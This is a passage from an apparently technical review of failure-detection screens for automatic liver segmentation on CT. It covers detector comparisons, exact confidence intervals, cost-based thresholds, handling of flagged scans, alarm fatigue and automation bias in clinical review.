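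4. The most experienced radiologist labelled the validation outlines as successes or failures. For each detector, the group chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on these scans.
5. Three readers rated every test outline from 1 to 5. They were two radiologists, with seven and three years of experience, and a postdoctoral researcher in interventional radiology. A rating of 3 or below meant that a tenth or more of the liver slices needed editing, and the outline counted as a failure if at least two readers gave it such a rating.
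6. The group ran six detectors on the test scans with the thresholds fixed.

Three of the detectors use only the model's output scores. The other three measure disagreement among the five networks, which adds little computation because the software already runs all five. Bennett and colleagues introduced pairwise surface Dice in this study because agreement at the boundary reflects clinical acceptability better than agreement in volume. The table gives the number of failures each detector flagged, calculated from the published sensitivities.

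| Detector | Internal: failures flagged | Internal: specificity | Internal: AUROC | External: failures flagged | External: specificity | External: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 7 of 13 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2 of 5 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 4 of 13 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 2 of 13 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 1 of 5 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Ensemble spread | 10 of 13 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
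| Pairwise Dice | 11 of 13 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 5 of 5 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 13 of 13 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 5 of 5 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Pairwise surface Dice caught every failure in both test sets. Its specificity fell from 0.88 on the internal scans to 0.77 on the external ones, so it raised more false alarms on scans from other hospitals, though it still ranked failures almost perfectly there. The three detectors that use disagreement all caught more failures than the three that use output scores.

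This agrees with the Zenk benchmark and fits the most common type of failure, since networks trained on different subsets of the data may end the outline at different places in an enlarged left lobe. Bennett and colleagues also mapped the uncertainty on one scan with extensive metastases, and both the softmax and ensemble maps highlighted the areas that the outline had missed. At least on that scan, the model's own uncertainty showed where the error was. Woodland and colleagues proposed using a generative model for this.

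None of the six detectors was a generative screen, so the results set a standard for one to meet but don't show how close it would come. The filtering also removed scans of the wrong body region and scans unfit for diagnosis, on which a generative screen would probably do best.

The definition of failure may have made the test easier. For pairwise surface Dice, sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.64 on the validation scans and 1.88 on the internal test scans. Detectors usually do slightly worse on new scans than on the ones used to set the threshold. The total probably rose here because one radiologist's labels included many borderline cases, whereas the majority vote kept mainly the clear failures. If that radiologist's labels alone had defined failure, the detector would probably have missed some of the roughly 40 failures in the internal test.

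### What 13 out of 13 can prove

Bennett and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for the sensitivity of pairwise surface Dice. They calculated it by bootstrapping, drawing 2,000 random samples of scans from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the sensitivity for each. The detector had flagged all 13 failures in the test set, so the sensitivity was 1.00 in every sample. Bootstrapping cannot account for types of failure missing from those 13.

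An exact interval avoids this problem by asking which true sensitivities are compatible with the result. If the true sensitivity is p and the failures are independent, the chance of catching all n failures is pⁿ. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/n)

When a detector catches all 13 failures, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 0.75. A detector that misses one failure in four would still catch all 13 about 2% of the time. For the five external failures, the lower limit is 0.48. If sensitivity is the same at all hospitals, the 18 failures can be pooled, which raises the limit to 0.81.

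The same problem affects the energy score. It flagged none of the five external failures, and its published interval is 0.00 to 0.00, but the exact interval is 0.00 to 0.52.

The small number of failures also limits comparisons between detectors. Pairwise surface Dice caught 18 failures and pairwise Dice caught 16, so the two methods differed on only two. If they were equally good, both differences would favour the same method half the time, which is why the published p-value for sensitivity is 0.5. The advantages in AUROC and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) were statistically significant. Both measures also use the 482 valid scans.

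Showing with the same method that a detector's sensitivity exceeds 0.90 would require it to catch 36 out of 36 failures. At the internal failure rate of 13 in 400, finding 36 failures would take about 1,100 scans. Showing that sensitivity exceeds 0.95 would take 72 failures and about 2,200 scans, and more if the detector missed any.

Pairwise surface Dice caught all 18 failures in this study, so no other detector could have found more. But if its true sensitivity is closer to 0.75 than to 1, it would miss some failures in a larger study, and a generative screen might catch some of those.

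### Collecting enough failures

Corrupting scans artificially can produce failures with less effort than finding them among routine scans. Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues first reported the head CT experiment in *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation* (2022). Whenever they flipped a scan, they also flipped its reference mask, so they could still judge the segmentation. They noted that low likelihood would not necessarily go with poor segmentation, which is a good reason to test for the link. But their 705 corrupted scans came from only 47 heads, so the set carries much less information than scans of 705 patients would. Graham and colleagues named real clinical data as the next step.

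Zenk and colleagues accept artificial scans if they are realistic, but warn against corrupting the masks instead. A corrupted mask does not change the output of a detector that relies on the segmentation model's features or on disagreement between networks, because the model did not produce that mask. A generative screen that receives only the scan would also give the same score however the tester altered the mask.

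The tester can also add scans known to be difficult, such as those with ascites or a previous embolisation. This can show which failures a screen detects, but the tester should report the results separately from those on routine scans. Otherwise, the added scans would make failures look more common, and alarms more reliable, than they are in practice.

### A checklist for a generative screen

A hospital could test a generative screen in the same way as Bennett and colleagues tested the other detectors:

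1. Fix the version of the segmentation model and write down what counts as a failure. Use the same readers and the same rule for the scans that set the threshold and the scans that test it.
2. Take routine scans, one per patient, that neither the segmentation model nor the generative model has trained on. If the screen is meant to stop scans of the wrong body region, leave those scans in and report them separately.
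3. Decide how slice scores combine into one score per scan, and set the threshold on validation scans only.
4. Have readers rate the outlines without knowing the screen's scores. They should rate every scan, or all flagged scans and a random sample of the rest. If they rate only flagged scans, no missed failure can come to light and sensitivity will appear to be 1.00. With a one-in-ten sample of unflagged scans, each failure found there stands for about ten.
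5. Run pairwise surface Dice and the simple intensity histogram on the same scans. Count the failures that only the generative screen flags, and the false alarms that only it raises.
6. Report the numbers of failures and valid scans flagged, with exact intervals, as well as the AUROC. Add a risk-coverage curve if there are reference masks or graded ratings.
7. Repeat the test on scans from other hospitals without changing the threshold.

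Bennett and colleagues could add a generative screen to their comparison without collecting new labels, because readers have already rated the outlines for their 500 test scans. Computing time is not a serious obstacle. The slow StyleGAN2 search takes about an hour and a half per scan, so eight GPUs could process all 500 in about four days.

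## Choosing the threshold and handling flagged scans

A screen that ranks scans well still needs a threshold. The best threshold depends on how often the segmentation model fails and how serious a missed failure is compared with a false alarm, and AUROC reflects neither factor.

### Putting a cost on each error

Let π be the share of scans on which the segmentation fails, C₁ the cost of a failure that the screen lets through, and C₂ the cost of holding back a valid scan. If a threshold τ gives a sensitivity Se(τ) and a specificity Sp(τ), the expected cost per scan is

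cost(τ) = π · [1 − Se(τ)] · C₁ + (1 − π) · [1 − Sp(τ)] · C₂

The best threshold minimizes the total harm from misses and false flags, and it depends on C₁ and C₂ only through their ratio. If a miss is as bad as 20 false flags, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each additional failure caught adds fewer than 20 false flags.

C₂ is mostly a reader's time. C₁ is harder to estimate, partly because a clinician normally checks the outline and may correct it. Suppose using a bad outline does as much harm as 200 false flags. C₁ is then equivalent to 20 false flags if clinicians correct nine in ten of the failures that pass the screen, and 100 if they correct only half.

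In the internal test by Bennett and colleagues, pairwise surface Dice wrongly flagged about 46 of 387 valid scans (specificity 0.88). It also flagged all 13 failures, so roughly one flag in five was a real failure. A reader who spent three minutes on each of the 59 flagged scans would need about three hours. On the external scans, it flagged about 22 valid scans and five real failures, a similar ratio.

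By this measure, the screen is worth having if a miss is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a false flag (46/13). Temperature scaling had a higher specificity, 0.96, with about 15 false flags, but it missed 11 failures. However bad a miss is relative to a false flag, at least one of the alternatives, pairwise surface Dice or no screen, would have been better than temperature scaling.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the problem is. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of head CT software, estimates that 40% to 50% of alerts are false among unselected emergency patients, and that the share is lower in groups where bleeding is more common. Similarly, if a liver segmentation model rarely fails, a larger share of its screen's flags will be false.

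### Youden's J and a cap on risk

Bennett and colleagues chose their thresholds by maximising Youden's J:

J = Se + Sp − 1

J is 0 for a detector that flags scans at random and 1 for a perfect one. It can be calculated without estimating costs, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it ignores both the costs and the failure rate. Maximising J minimises the expected cost only if πC₁ = (1 − π)C₂, so a hospital that chooses its threshold this way implicitly assumes that a miss is (1 − π)/π times as costly as a false flag. That ratio is about 7 at the failure rate in the validation set and about 30 at the rate in the internal test set.

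Another approach is to limit the risk and automate as much as possible within the limit. Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026), in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, set a minimum quality Q, such as a Dice of 0.7, and a maximum risk R. An outline skips review if the detector's certainty is at least t. They define

gain: g(t) = P(certainty ≥ t and quality ≥ Q)

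risk: r(t) = P(certainty ≥ t and quality < Q)

and choose the t that gives the largest gain while keeping r(t) at or below R. They then redraw the test scans at random many times to find a gain that they can expect with 95% confidence.

In Rimez and colleagues' worked example, on tumours in abdominal CT with R at 5%, at least 27% of all outlines could skip review and meet the standard, and at most 68% would go to a reader. Their formula measures risk as a share of all scans, so up to 5 in every 32 unreviewed outlines, or 16%, could be poor, although they describe the result as fewer than 5% of the automated outlines falling below the standard. To limit the risk among unreviewed outlines, a hospital would have to cap r/(g + r) instead.

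The confidence bound also covers only the gain. The risk is a point estimate from the test scans. Four missed failures in 400 scans give an estimated risk of 1%, but the true risk could be as high as 2.5%.

For the liver model, a 5% cap would have no effect. The failure rate in the internal test was 3%, so accepting every outline would satisfy the cap. A 1% cap would allow four misses in 400 scans, so the screen would have to catch at least nine of the 13 failures.

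Rimez and colleagues tested tumour models on four sets of scans with R at 3%. On brain MRI, more than half of the outlines could skip review with a minimum Dice of 0.7, but no more than 40% could with a minimum of 0.8. For pancreatic tumours, most combinations of model and detector could not let through more good outlines than the number of bad ones the cap allowed. The ranking of the detectors also changed with Q and R, so the best detector at one hospital's settings may not be the best at another's.

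One of their four detectors resembles a generative screen. Part of the segmentation network reconstructs the scan, and the full network segments both the original and the reconstruction. A low Dice score between the two masks is treated as a warning. This method ignores reconstruction errors that don't change the segmented outline, whereas the StyleGAN2 score counts all reconstruction errors.

### What different AUROCs mean at a threshold

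The AUROCs that Woodland and colleagues published in 2025 can be turned into approximate false-flag rates. Suppose that the scores of the two groups follow normal distributions with equal variance and means d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that catches 90% of the abnormal group flags a share Φ(1.28 − d) of the other group.

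For needles, the AUROC of 0.69 gives d = 0.70, and catching 90% of the needle cases would also flag about 72% of the scans without needles. For the head and neck, the AUROC of 0.96 gives d = 2.48, and catching 90% of cases would flag only about 12% of ordinary scans. These figures are illustrative, because the published AUROCs describe single slices and the real scores may not be normally distributed.

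The table extends the example to two hypothetical screens with these AUROCs for separating failures from valid scans, at a failure rate of 13 in 400.

| How the threshold is set | AUROC 0.69: failures caught | AUROC 0.69: valid scans flagged | AUROC 0.96: failures caught | AUROC 0.96: valid scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, if a miss costs 10 false flags | 11% | 3% | 79% | 5% |
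| Youden's J | 64% | 36% | 89% | 11% |
| Catch 90% of failures | 90% | 72% | 90% | 12% |
| Lowest cost, if a miss costs 100 false flags | 98% | 92% | 96% | 23% |

With an AUROC of 0.69, the best threshold flags either almost no scans or almost all of them, depending on how heavily the hospital weighs a miss against an unnecessary review. The hospital could do nearly as well by dropping the screen in the first case and reviewing every scan in the second. With an AUROC of 0.96, the screen is useful under either weighting.

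### Why a threshold stops fitting

Bennett and colleagues set their thresholds on scans with a failure rate of 13% and tested them on scans with a rate of 3%. Much of that drop came from the switch from one radiologist's labels to a majority vote, since by that radiologist's labels alone, the rate stayed between 10% and 13%. A hospital whose failure rate appears to fall should therefore first check whether its readers still define failure the same way.

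A real change in the failure rate also matters. If sensitivity stayed at 1.00 and specificity at 0.88, about 55% of flags would be real failures at a failure rate of 13%, compared with 22% at the lower internal test rate. The threshold that minimizes expected harm would also be higher at the lower rate. Keeping the old threshold there would be justified only if a miss were about 4.5 times as harmful as before. Youden's J would not reflect the change because it does not depend on the failure rate.

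Scores can shift even if the failure rate does not. With the same threshold, pairwise surface Dice flagged 12% of valid internal scans and 23% of valid external ones. The screen flagged a scan when the average surface Dice between the networks' outlines fell below 0.9967. That is close to the maximum of 1, so retrained networks that agreed slightly less could trigger many more flags.

Bennett and colleagues warn that updating the segmentation model may require a new search for failures in order to recalibrate the threshold. An update changes the outlines, and with them the scores of detectors based on disagreement, while a generative screen's scores stay the same. In both cases the old list of failures is out of date, because the new model may segment those scans well and fail on others. The search is slow when failures are rare.

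A clinic may also have to change models at short notice. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* describes a clinic that temporarily lost its contouring software because Australia's medical device regulator changed its requirements. Staff had to make more frequent and more serious corrections to the replacement's contours. The clinic would immediately have had to recheck any threshold set for the first product.

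The share of scans that the screen flags can serve as an early warning, and tracking it requires no labels. At MD Anderson's internal rate of 15%, a batch of 100 scans should produce about 15 flags, give or take seven. The 100 external scans produced 27, which is above that range and would have given a warning. A steady rate is less informative, because the segmentation model could start to fail on scans that the screen does not flag.

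### One quality standard for every image

Fournel, Bartoli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Difficulty Estimation for Image-Specific Medical Image Segmentation Quality Control* against defining failure by a single Dice cutoff for all images, because experts agree closely on some images and much less on others. An outline with a Dice of 0.70 may be as good as a second expert's on a difficult image but clearly worse on an easy one.

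Three radiologists outlined Covid-19 lesions on 7,740 CT slices, and one of them outlined the lesions again two weeks later. The average agreement was a Dice score of 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between slices. The radiologists agreed least on lesions with a fragmented texture or a complicated shape.

The group then trained models to predict how well experts would agree on each slice, using the scan, an automatic outline and a map of the segmentation networks' uncertainty. The average error was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 for assuming an agreement of 0.68 on every slice. For two example patients with actual agreement of 0.85 and 0.56, the method predicted 0.82 and 0.60.

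To estimate the benefit, Fournel and colleagues drew a random Dice score for each slice and counted the score as good if it exceeded the experts' agreement on that slice.

| Cutoff | Good outlines kept | Bad outlines rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 for every slice | 2,846 of 3,734 (76%) | 2,958 of 4,006 (74%) |
| Predicted for each slice | 3,274 of 3,734 (88%) | 3,500 of 4,006 (87%) |

The simulation assumes that each outline's Dice score is known, but a hospital does not know it for a new scan. It also draws the scores regardless of how difficult each slice is, although a real model would probably do worse on the slices that experts find hard. The gain in practice is therefore uncertain. It is likely to be smaller for the liver than for Covid-19 lesions, because the liver's border is usually clearer.

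Dice also doesn't measure how easy an error is to fix. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* notes that missing slices at the end of an organ lower the score but take little work to correct, whereas very irregular borders led reviewers to reject an outline. How serious an error is also depends on what the outline is for. A missing piece of the left lobe of the liver may be harmless when a physician checks the margin around a tumour on the right, but it is serious when a surgeon needs the volume of liver that will remain after surgery. A hospital could account for this by weighting misses differently for each use, which would give each use its own threshold.

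### Redrawing the outline

The safest response to a flag is to have a person outline the organ. At 30 minutes per liver, outlining all 59 flagged livers by hand would take almost 30 hours. If checking each of the model's outlines took three minutes, checking them all first and redrawing only the 13 failures would take about nine and a half hours.

The drawback of the faster route is that a bad starting outline can influence the correction. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026), 13 physicians corrected outlines of the treatment target in bladder cancer. Each physician corrected outlines from different algorithms on different occasions, without knowing which algorithm had drawn them. The researchers compared the corrected outlines at places where two algorithms differed by more than 5 mm.

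In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that started farther from the truth was still farther from it after the physicians' corrections. The physicians made the larger correction to the worse outline in 119 comparisons, but they usually did not correct it enough.

Guberina and colleagues chose places with large disagreements, so the effect may be weaker on typical outlines, but a failed outline is not typical. If a flagged scan has a large error, it may be better to hide the model's outline and draw a new one. The physicians received no warning about which outlines were poor, so the study does not show whether a flag would have led them to correct more.

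### Showing the suspect region

A screen can also show the reader which part of the scan to check. Woodland and colleagues propose this use for their generative model, whose best setting located 70% of needles and 93% of ascites. A reader who looks only at the highlighted patch would miss an error elsewhere.

*Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025) measured how such a display affects the way readers correct outlines. Four oncologists corrected automatic outlines of the prostate and rectum on 35 MRI scans, then corrected the same outlines again at least four weeks later with a coloured map of where ten networks disagreed. Three of the four worked faster with the map, saving between 0.7 and 2 minutes per patient.

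On the prostate, the map mainly affected the areas of lowest uncertainty, where the oncologists edited 50% fewer voxels. The researchers had expected it to draw attention to uncertain areas. The study had no independent reference to show whether the skipped edits were unnecessary, in which case the map saved effort, or whether some would have corrected confident errors, in which case it did harm. The oncologists always reviewed the scans without the map first, so familiarity with the scans could also explain part of the change.

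The oncologists' comments included a concern that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured area. A patch from a generative screen could have the same effect. The study's original outlines were also good, with a median Dice of 0.97 to 0.99 against the corrected versions, so the results provide little evidence of how readers would handle a failed outline.

When a scan is too long to check in full, the hospital can set how much of it to review instead of setting a threshold. Brioso, Mondo and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net*, outlined the spleen and lymph nodes on CT scans that averaged 237 slices. They ranked voxels by entropy and measured how well the most uncertain 0% to 5% matched the segmentation errors. The match was best when they averaged several saved versions of the model from one training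 run and applied temperature scaling.

Five percent of an average scan in that study is about 21 litres, so a useful limit would have to be much lower. The same idea works for whole scans. A department with time for 20 extra reviews could check the 20 highest scores in every 400 scans. This makes the workload predictable, but the department would review 20 scans whether the batch contained no failures or 40.

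### Using part of the result

Part of a flagged scan's outline may still be usable if the task doesn't require all of it. For example, a physician checking the margin around an ablated tumour in the right lobe of the liver may be able to use the outline there even if the screen has highlighted the stomach. Measuring total volume requires the whole outline, but a reader could redraw the suspect slices and keep the rest.

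The software can also report a range when an outline is doubtful. If some networks include 150 ml of fluid beside a 1,500 ml liver and others leave it out, the software could report 1,500 to 1,650 ml and let a clinician decide. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a similar approach for prostate treatment, in which software draws a 95% confidence band around the target instead of a single line. According to the review, a single outline can hide ambiguity and influence the person checking it.

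Keeping only part of a flagged scan's segmentation is riskier with a generative screen than with a map of disagreement, because the generative screen highlights unusual content, not segmentation errors. Someone still has to check the part the hospital intends to keep.

### Why discarding flagged scans does harm

Rejecting a head scan sent to a liver model does no harm, because the liver outline would have been useless. But a patient whose abdominal scan is flagged still needs treatment, and patients with rare anatomy, heavy disease or previous surgery are more likely to be flagged. If the hospital simply drops their scans from the automated process, these patients wait longer or go without a measurement that other patients receive.

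In research, discarding flagged scans changes the group under study. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have an enlarged left lobe, and that a screen flags 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. Discarding the flagged scans leaves 875 patients, 20 of whom have an enlarged lobe, so their share falls from 5% to 2.3%. Researchers would underestimate average liver volume, and a study of how liver size affects treatment would lose many of its most informative cases.

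The size of imaging archives creates pressure to automate screening. Woodland and colleagues report that the archive that supplied their chest X-ray test images had acquired 573,506 imaging studies by October 2025, of which 374,785 had gone through quality assessment and harmonisation. Their generative model helped find images that did not belong, such as a page of scanning instructions. But it had trouble reconstructing surgical clips, and deleting every X-ray with clips would remove patients who had had surgery.

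Bennett and colleagues suggest using the scores in large research studies to choose which scans a person should check. *A semi‐automated workflow for cohort‐wise preparation of radiotherapy data for dose‐response modeling* takes this approach. In a test on 50 patients, an experienced oncologist reviewed the flagged outlines to decide whether they were seriously wrong. Nobody manually reviewed the unflagged outlines, so any failures among them would have entered the data unnoticed. Researchers can correct flagged scans where possible, check a sample of the others, and report how many patients they excluded and why.

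### False alarms and tired readers

Woodland and colleagues raised the possibility of alarm fatigue in their 2023 StyleGAN2 paper, and newer studies of other clinical software support the concern. Experts interviewed for *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* said that staff who receive too many false alarms may ignore them or be unable to follow them up.

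*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used a program that marks possible bleeding on head CT. Only 12 agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 agreed that the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Twenty said frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions. Only two trusted the program when it disagreed with their first impression.

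Radiologists blamed false alerts from disease-detection software on calcifications, motion and streaks, which could also cause a generative screen to flag a scan that the segmentation model handles well. Seven of the written comments mentioned results that arrived late or not at all. A StyleGAN2 search lasting an hour and a half would also deliver results too late for urgent work.

### Trusting a scan because it has no flag

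The opposite danger is that readers check scans less carefully when no warning appears. Only four of the 65 radiologists in that survey said they examined a scan less thoroughly after a negative result. But people may not notice or admit such a change, and experiments that record behaviour are more worrying.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) tested 51 participants who labelled medical images with AI advice. Judged against the original labels, participants appeared to accept both false alarms and misses from the AI. Judged against an independent standard from radiologists, every remaining case of over-reliance was a miss, where the participant wrongly agreed with the AI that nothing was wrong. A reviewer could make the same mistake by accepting a bad outline on an unflagged scan, although the experiment did not involve segmentation or a second program that screens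 for failures.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding potentially harmful AI predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. The study divided 259 clinicians into groups that worked without AI, with all its predictions, or with some potentially harmful predictions withheld. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, then added errors to imitate an imperfect screen.

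*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), apparently citing the same experiment, reports that clinicians told that the model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians without a model. One possible reason is that they took the missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find. That mistake seems less likely when a liver outline is missing, since the gap is obvious and someone still has to draw the outline. For a model that outlines bleeds or tumours, the message about a flagged scan should state clearly that the software has not assessed it.

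### Review, approval and monitoring

Human review is not a reliable way to catch what a screen misses. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, gave five physicists at MD Anderson 20 automatically generated plans for prostate radiotherapy, four of which had a deliberately incorrect safety margin around the target. Two physicists did not comment on margins and missed all four errors. The other three found all four but also objected to many correct margins, with specificities of 13%, 31% and 63%.

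Court and colleagues recommend alerts that appear while the user can still fix the problem, and they warn against alarm fatigue. For a segmentation screen, this means showing the flag when a user opens the outline, before anyone measures a volume or plans a treatment from it.

Hospitals also need to record who has checked each contour. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* reports that staff were sometimes unsure whether anyone had checked an automatic contour before the plan was approved. A label such as "not flagged" could add to this confusion if colleagues read it as "checked", so the software should record the screening result and the human check separately.

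The intended use of approved software limits what a threshold can be used for. According to Guberina and colleagues, the systems with US clearance or a European CE mark for adapting radiotherapy during a session are meant to assist qualified clinicians, who must review and approve the structures the systems draw. Clinicians can use a score to decide which scans to check most closely, but a low score cannot replace the review. Rimez and colleagues count unreviewed outlines as a gain, but leaving outlines unreviewed would go beyond the intended use. They also argue that the EU's AI Act requires measurable performance and safety guarantees, and they present their method as a first step towards evaluations that meet such requirements.

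*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, proposes monitoring deployed software by tracking how often clinicians disagree with it, periodically testing clinicians without it, and recording why they accept or reject its output. The review finds that wrong AI prompts can mislead radiologists in experiments, but that nobody has established how often this causes harm in routine practice. A hospital with a segmentation screen could start by recording the score, the software versions, the reader's verdict and the time spent on corrections for every flagged scan and a random sample of the others. It could then use the failures in these records to reset the threshold, and estimate how much staff time each false flag takes.
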